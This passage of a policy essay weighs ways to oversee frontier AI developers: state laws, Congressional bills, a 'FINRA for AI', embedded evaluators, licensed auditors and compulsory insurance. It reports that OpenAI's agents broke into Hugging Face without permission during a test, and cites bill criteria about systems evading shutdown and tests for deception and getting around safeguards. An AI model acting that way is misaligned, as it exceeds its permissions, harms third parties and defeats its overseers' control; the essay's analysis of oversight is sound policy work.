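California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes. If delaying a model by a week would cost the developer much more than that, the fine won't change its decision. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion.

A law with small fines can still help. A finding that a developer broke the law would embarrass it and might help victims who sue for negligence. Executives who are willing to miss a voluntary deadline may hesitate to ignore a legal one, because their lawyers will object. But these effects should be strongest for companies that care about their reputation, which are already less likely to behave recklessly.

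#### Anthropic's two policies

Binding laws can also make companies more careful about what they promise. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The framework covers risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI systems. Anthropic said the voluntary policy would continue to describe what the company considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law.

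This arrangement makes sense for Anthropic. If every ambitious promise could lead to a fine, the company would have good reason to make fewer of them, and the public would lose something. But the arrangement also means that Anthropic's most demanding promises may be the ones no regulator can enforce. Its promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, was in the voluntary policy.

A legislature can avoid this problem by setting minimum standards itself, so that the law doesn't depend on how much a company is willing to write down. But the legislature then has to know what the minimum should be.

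### Do regulators know enough?

California's incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York is setting up a specialist office in its Department of Financial Services, but it will have to compete with AI companies for experts. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, though many worked on other things, such as research funding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has roughly 2,800 employees and keeps at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

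An AI regulator may not need many staff, since there are only a few frontier developers. But those staff need to be able to tell when a developer's tests are bad, or the regulator could repeat the FAA's mistake with the 737 MAX.

Governments can build this expertise. Since 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute has hired researchers from leading AI companies and tested models before their release. But it depends on the companies for access and has no power to stop a release. A regulator would need similar experts and the legal power the institute lacks.

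Legislation is also slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers then had to add rules for general-purpose models. Regulators could not fine companies for breaking those rules until more than five years after the proposal. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect about 18 months later. If a law names particular tests, they could be obsolete before anyone has to comply.

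SB 53 handles the need for flexibility fairly well by letting companies update their own frameworks and requiring a state agency to review the law's definitions every year. But the more a law leaves to companies for this reason, the more it resembles the self-policing it was supposed to improve.

### Government pressure without a statute

The government intervenes in AI companies' business even without a federal law. In June 2026, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company had to suspend the models for nearly three weeks. The administration also pressured OpenAI over a launch.

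Export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department can require a single company to get a license by sending it a letter, without asking for public comment, and the courts have little power to review such decisions. This makes export controls a fast way to stop a dangerous model, but also a tempting way to punish a company that the administration dislikes. The administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February.

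The problem in June, whatever the motive, was that no statute defined how dangerous a model had to be before the government would step in, or what developers could do to get it released. An official could have used the same power in the same way out of concern for safety or out of vindictiveness.

The administration's general policy has been hard to predict too. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release. In August, leading AI companies met officials at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules, but the resulting rulebook stayed private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). By the end of September, Trump was praising self-policing, which Crowell & Moring describes as apparently going "in the other direction".

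A good statute would restrict the government as well as the companies. It could define the danger that justifies blocking a model, require officials to give reasons, and let the developer appeal to a court. This gives people who distrust the Trump administration, or any other, a reason to support regulation even if they trust AI companies. But the statute would have to be well written. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would give the commerce secretary a great deal of power, and a vague definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" could make the current uncertainty permanent.

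### The case against new rules

#### China

If American developers have to stop for safety reviews and Chinese developers don't, China might catch up. This would matter for safety too, because the less careful country might then build the most powerful systems. This is a strong objection to a long licensing process. It is much weaker against requirements to publish a safety framework or report a breach, which take some staff time but hardly slow research.

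Chinese developers are regulated too. Since 2023, China has required security assessments and registration for many public AI services. These rules mostly control political content, so they do little to prevent catastrophes, but they show that a country can compete in AI while requiring companies to get approval before a launch.

The administration's own trade policy also weakens its argument. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping its H200 chips to China. Advanced chips would probably help Chinese developers more than an incident report would slow American ones.

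#### Cost

According to Keith, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association worries that states will define AI products differently, leaving businesses unable to tell which rules apply to them. He expects some services to leave states where compliance is too difficult. This is a serious concern for laws on ordinary uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

Frontier laws are different because they cover few companies. The FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast. Informal rules can also be worse for small companies than written ones, because a start-up can read a statute but can't comply with a private rulebook or secure an invitation to the White House.

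#### Open models

A law that required developers to monitor how people use their models might effectively ban open models. Researchers and small businesses use open models because they can study, change and run them without depending on a large company.

The accord has the same problem, since the signatories promised to monitor their models "during training and deployment", and Meta has released many open models. A well-designed law can avoid the problem by focusing on what the developer does before release, when it can still test the model and decide not to publish it. SB 53 mostly works this way. The drawback is that nobody may be able to undo a mistake after release, which is a reason for stricter testing of the most capable open models.

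#### Rules that come too early

Nobody is sure how to measure whether a frontier model is safe. If Congress chose the wrong test, companies might spend their time passing it and neglect real dangers. After an accident, they would also have the excuse that they had done what the law required. Amodei gave a similar reason for not wanting strict rules in 2023.

Some duties don't depend on knowing the right safety test. We don't need a theory of AI safety to decide that a company whose AI agents break into someone's computers should tell the victim. The law could also require companies to preserve records, protect whistleblowers and let inspectors in before anyone agrees on a safety standard. These duties would help regulators learn what the standard should be.

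That reply doesn't justify every bill. Someone has to decide how dangerous a model must be before the government can stop it, and a mistake could deprive people of useful medicine or software. But waiting for certainty also has risks, especially if the first clear evidence of a danger could be a disaster.

### What is Congress considering?

There was no existing federal law for the accord to replace. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 29 September, the day Trump signed the accord, Senate opponents blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory.

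Crowell & Moring describes many of the competing proposals, some of which members haven't yet introduced:

| Proposal | Main supporters | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Require audits and incident reports, and allow emergency orders against a model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists |
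| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna | Ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu | Require a way to shut systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order it after certain catastrophes |
| SAFE AI Act | Warner | Set up a federal process to test and verify models |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley, Murphy | Let people sue when AI agents hack them |

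The strictest bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines superintelligence partly by whether a system can speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents have already got into Hugging Face without permission, and developers already use AI in their research. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban might cover products that people use every day, but if a system had to meet all of them, the ban might not cover anything until a model could already resist being shut down.

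The FRONTIER Act has a better chance of becoming law, and it is getting stricter. Lori Trahan's November outline adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. That could make the bill easier to pass in a Democratic House but harder to get past Trump.

Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so supporters will have to reintroduce them. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to work on legislation. States may well act before Congress does. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Utah's Doug Fiefia plans to bring back the Republican safety bill that the White House helped defeat in February.

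## Could an industry body or outside auditors stand in for a regulator?

An industry body or outside auditors could do much of a regulator's daily work, and might do some of it better, because they can pay for experts whom governments struggle to hire. But they would still need a government to make every developer take part, prevent developers from choosing the most lenient checker, and act when a developer ignores a warning.

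People have proposed four main arrangements for AI. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency's supervision. Embedded evaluators work inside a company. Licensed auditors are private firms that a government approves. Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to check how safe their customers are.

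| Arrangement | Who appoints the checker | Who pays | What the checker can see | What the checker can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA, the SRO for American brokers | Its board, under a federal law | Member firms | Members' records | A firm's or broker's business, subject to appeal |
| Demis Hassabis's proposed SRO for AI | A board that includes independent experts | Mostly AI companies | New models, up to 30 days before release | Nothing at first, later a release in the US |
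| Embedded evaluators | The AI company | The company, or the evaluator's donors | Whatever the company agrees to show | Nothing |
| Licensed auditors | Usually the company, from an approved list | The company | Whatever the law or contract covers | A release, if the law requires the auditor's approval |
| Compulsory insurance | The company, or a law that creates one insurer | The company, through premiums | Whatever the insurer demands before it offers cover | Any activity the law forbids without cover |

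### When a company pays its own checker

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade the securities they built out of mortgages. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous one. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Some of these mistakes were honest, since few people expected house prices to fall across the country. But a more pessimistic agency would have lost customers.

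The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit. This was about 0.6 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled the account had much more to lose than the firm did. Accounting firms also reviewed each other's work at the time, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review about a month after Enron went bankrupt.

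Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors, and by banning auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Private firms still do the audits, and the companies being audited still pay for them. The board's inspectors found significant deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The inspectors choose many audits because those audits look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Still, auditors often do poor work even with a regulator watching them.

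The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when about 59 percent did. For roughly half of 473 plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Their plants also polluted less, presumably because the state could shut them down if an honest auditor caught them.

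An AI audit would be harder to check than a measurement of smoke. But a government could copy much of the Gujarat design by assigning the auditors, setting their fees and repeating some of their tests.

### How FINRA polices brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees more than 3,000 American broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for their customers or themselves. Nearly all firms that deal with the public have to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects members, and can fine, suspend or expel them.

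The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and must approve its rules. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" those rules. A member that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who can't have a significant business relationship with a member.

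FINRA's critics think it is too gentle with the firms that pay for it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of putting brokerages before investors, according to *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026). Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, said that some large firms would rather pay an occasional fine "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations". FINRA can label high-risk firms as "restricted" to warn investors, but Kahn reports that it labeled none in the first year it had that power. The consulting firm SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms on securities lawsuits, so it may be inclined to see misconduct, but it based its list on public records.

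The SEC's supervision hasn't always made up for these weaknesses. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had held senior positions at FINRA's predecessor, and his firm was a FINRA member. FINRA missed the fraud and later said its authority didn't cover the part of his business where it took place. The SEC did have that authority and had received several detailed warnings, but it missed the fraud too.

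FINRA also does work that the SEC would find hard to replace. It inspects thousands of firms without taxpayer money and suspends or bars hundreds of brokers in a typical year. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes that SROs can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. FINRA's structure supports that conclusion, since federal law requires most brokerage firms to join and a federal agency approves its rules.

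### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that its board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need top researchers and a lot of computing power.

The body would classify models as frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of tests. At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangers such as hacking ability, help with biological weapons, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. It would work with federal agencies where national security was involved. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in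 the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

Hassabis wants the body to eventually develop its own secret tests. Early on, it would design tests with the developers, who could then train a model to pass them without making it safer. That risk is a good reason to pay for an expert staff. He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough, but Congress would probably have to change antitrust law or order the slowdown itself.

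In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped to have the body running "before year-end". The idea quickly gained support. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent body that would vet models with help from industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the SEC would have supervised the body. The accord that Trump signed in September didn't create such a body.

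Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who now runs a safety nonprofit, understood why Hassabis wanted to begin with voluntary tests. But he told Kahn that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory tests. Otherwise a developer could skip any test it expected to fail.

The proposal also focuses on releases, but many of the known breaches of 2026 happened during training and testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a review 30 days before release might have come too late. Thomas would have the SRO inspect developers throughout each model's life, even if they use the model only internally. That would cover more of the danger but require far more access than Hassabis's version.

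#### Who would control the board?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that design choices will decide whether such a body works. Perhaps the most important choice is who sits on its board. Thomas would give independent governors two or three more seats than industry governors. Developers would elect the industry governors together, making it harder for one company to push through rules that hurt its rivals.

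But he would also require each new independent governor to win separate majorities of the industry governors and the independent ones. With FINRA's numbers, five of the ten industry governors could block any candidate. This would keep out people the industry considers incompetent, and also those it considers too strict.

His funding plan is better. The SRO would charge the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withhold a large part of the budget. The law would set a minimum and maximum charge, so companies couldn't underfund the SRO and the SRO couldn't grow without limit.

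Thomas also thinks an SRO could be more independent of politicians than a federal agency, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will but couldn't remove the SRO's board members. This should appeal to people who distrust the administration, although the agency supervising the SRO would still answer to the president.

#### Is it a regulator in disguise?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said in July that the idea had merit and was better than direct regulation, Kahn reports. By August he had changed his mind. On the *All-In* podcast he called it a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI" that would begin with voluntary standards and end with mandatory ones, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). Shortform's summary of the episode, *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), adds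 that he thought the body would in effect be a government agency with the power to approve models.

A few days earlier, Sacks had written on X that an AI regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". He compared it to the state offices where Americans wait to get a driver's license (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

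Sacks is largely right that the body would become a regulator. Hassabis says the tests should become mandatory, and a mandatory test before release is a form of licensing, whoever runs it. American courts would probably require government control. In 2022, a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private body write safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission had too little power to change them. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. In 2024, another appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An SRO that could block AI models without a government agency above it would therefore be vulnerable to legal challenge.

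An SRO could still be useful because it could hire people who can detect the dangers of advanced models. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarizes a paper on the constitutional question by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who thinks existing government systems are not suited to detecting those dangers. Thomas puts the cost of a top AI engineer at about $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would ever let an ordinary agency pay that.

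Better staffing would also shorten the queues. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, and a team takes 30 days to test each one. That is 900 days of work. Two teams working every day of the year could do 730, so the backlog would grow by nearly six models a year. Three teams could do 1,095 and would mostly keep up. A third team of 20 engineers would cost about $20 million a year, which the AI companies could easily afford. Each model would still take 30 days to test, though, and might have to wait if several developers submitted models at once.

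Shortform reports that Sacks also expects safety standards to shut out open models. This worry is harder to answer. Thomas would reduce the danger by having the supervising agency write the rules for open models instead of the SRO. Companies that compete with open models wouldn't write those rules, but they could still lobby the agency.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the promise. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Such an evaluator at OpenAI might have asked why staff let a test continue after an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

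Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Government examiners have worked on site at the largest American banks for decades, and a bank can't dismiss them or decide which records they see. If they find something dangerous, their agency can order the bank to stop. Anthropic's evaluators will have none of these powers unless the company or a law grants them.

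Even bank examiners often fail. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades run from London. About 110 examiners worked at the bank, but none had a desk in the unit responsible. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the bank's problems and had the power to act, but moved too slowly.

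People who spend years inside a company may also come to share its point of view. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to examine how it supervised banks, and he found that its staff deferred to the banks too much. Rotating evaluators between AI companies would help, although companies might object if evaluators who knew their secrets moved to a rival.

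#### How much can the evaluators see?

A promise of "employee-like" access is vague, because a new salesperson and a senior researcher can see very different things. To judge it, outsiders would need to know who can end the arrangement and whether evaluators can read training logs, attend meetings about releases, talk to employees in private, and publish criticism without permission.

In earlier reviews, outsiders saw much less than an employee can. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let them see only one week of its agents' activity. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with months for GPT-4. Both cases came before the September promises, so OpenAI could do better now, but its record is poor.

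#### How independent are they?

Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, which raises the same problem as Enron's deal with Andersen because Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt Anthropic's products. In December 2025, the two companies announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture employees would learn to use Claude. If Accenture reported that Claude was unsafe, it would hurt its own consulting business. American rules generally forbid an accounting firm to have such a direct business relationship with a company it audits.

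Accenture won't necessarily be lenient. Anthropic pays it $200 million a year, which is a small share of its revenue, and a scandal could cost it more than that. But Enron's payments were also a small share of Andersen's revenue.

METR, the nonprofit that Amodei cited as an example of an evaluator, is more independent financially. It has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Such connections are hard to avoid because many people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies that build them, and a ban on hiring these people would make evaluators more independent but less competent.

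METR also needs the companies' cooperation to do its work, so even an evaluator that takes no money from them has a reason not to anger them. A law that guaranteed access would reduce this pressure.

Funding ties are easier to manage if the public knows about them. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test for AI models. OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and answers, but Epoch didn't disclose this until OpenAI announced impressive results on the test that December. Some mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch admitted it should have been more open. OpenAI said it hadn't trained on the problems, and there is no public proof that it did. But the secrecy gave people a reason to doubt results that may have been honest.

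Embedded evaluators can't replace a regulator because they can't stop anything. But they could make a regulator much better informed, and Amodei now wants a law requiring every frontier developer to admit them.

### Auditors with a license

California's new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with auditors who may work outside the company. An early version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. This would have helped the state identify bad auditors, but it wouldn't have made auditors competent.

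SB 813 began in 2025 as a more ambitious plan. The state's attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI developers, and a certified developer would have had a defense if someone sued it for injury or property damage. That defense would have encouraged developers to sign up, but it would also have made lenient certifiers more attractive to them, because the certificate, like a top credit rating, would be worth having even if the check behind it was poor.

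Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed a more complete system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could withdraw the license of any that failed.

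Their proposal could encourage new ways of testing models, since nobody yet knows the best one. It also avoids asking legislators to choose the tests. But competition would be harmful if companies could choose a regulator for its leniency. Suppose one regulator charges $5 million and finds eight of every ten serious flaws, while another charges $2 million and finds four. A company that only wants approval will choose the second unless the government can detect the difference in quality.

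When accidents are common, the government can compare regulators by their results. For self-driving cars, it could count crashes per million miles and quickly identify a poor regulator. This doesn't work for catastrophes. Suppose a good regulator would allow one catastrophe every 200 years on average and a bad one would allow one every 50 years. After ten years, the good regulator would have about a 95 percent chance of a clean record, and the bad one would have about an 82 percent chance. The government would probably see no difference between them before a catastrophe happened.

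The government would therefore have to test the regulators directly. It could, for example, give each of them a model with known flaws and see how many they found. The government would need its own experts to do this, though fewer than it would need to inspect every developer. So private regulators could take over much of the testing, but the government would still have to license them, check their work and punish developers that refused to cooperate.

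### Insurance

An insurer that would have to pay for an AI disaster has a reason to prevent one. In the earlier example, a $10 million safeguard cut the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. An insurer covering the whole loss would expect to pay $50 million a year without the safeguard and $25 million with it. If the insurer passed on the savings, the developer would save $25 million in premiums by spending $10 million. Even a developer with only $500 million to lose would then have a reason to buy the safeguard, which the threat of a lawsuit alone wouldn't have given it.

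But insurance can also make a company careless, because the insurer will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers offset this enough, for instance by monitoring the companies they insure, charging risky ones more, or refusing to cover them. He thinks insurance is most likely to reduce harm from catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, since customers can already punish a company for a bad product by leaving.

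Trout doesn't expect the market to produce such insurance by itself. He wants a legal requirement that meets several conditions:

- It should cover catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude, and leave routine losses alone.
- One specialized insurer should cover the few leading developers. Competing insurers might charge too little or ask too few questions in order to win customers.
- The insurer should ideally be a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' disasters and have a reason to watch them.
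- A developer shouldn't be able to meet the requirement through an insurance company that it owns alone, because it would just be paying premiums to itself.

He also finds that insurance works best if the law makes a developer pay for a catastrophe even if no one can prove it was careless, or makes one company responsible for the whole loss. The insurer then spends less effort arguing about who was at fault.

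Trout, whose employer insures AI but didn't fund his paper, acknowledges that insurers have often failed to make their customers safer. Some have encouraged customers to comply only on paper or to hide information. After a hacking attack, for example, cyber insurers often have lawyers direct the investigation, and the lawyers may discourage a written report that victims could use in court. An AI insurer that did the same would make it harder for other developers to learn from an accident.

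Like a licensed regulator, an insurer has difficulty measuring rare risks. It has no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and if it guesses too low, a reckless developer pays too little for the risk it takes. An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy's limit. If the policy pays at most $5 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $5 billion or $500 billion.

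Insurance also depends heavily on the law. A developer that can't be sued has little to insure against, so a liability shield like the one OpenAI supported in Illinois would weaken an insurer's reason to demand safeguards. American nuclear operators must carry liability insurance and share the cost of a major accident at any reactor, but this insurance has never replaced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
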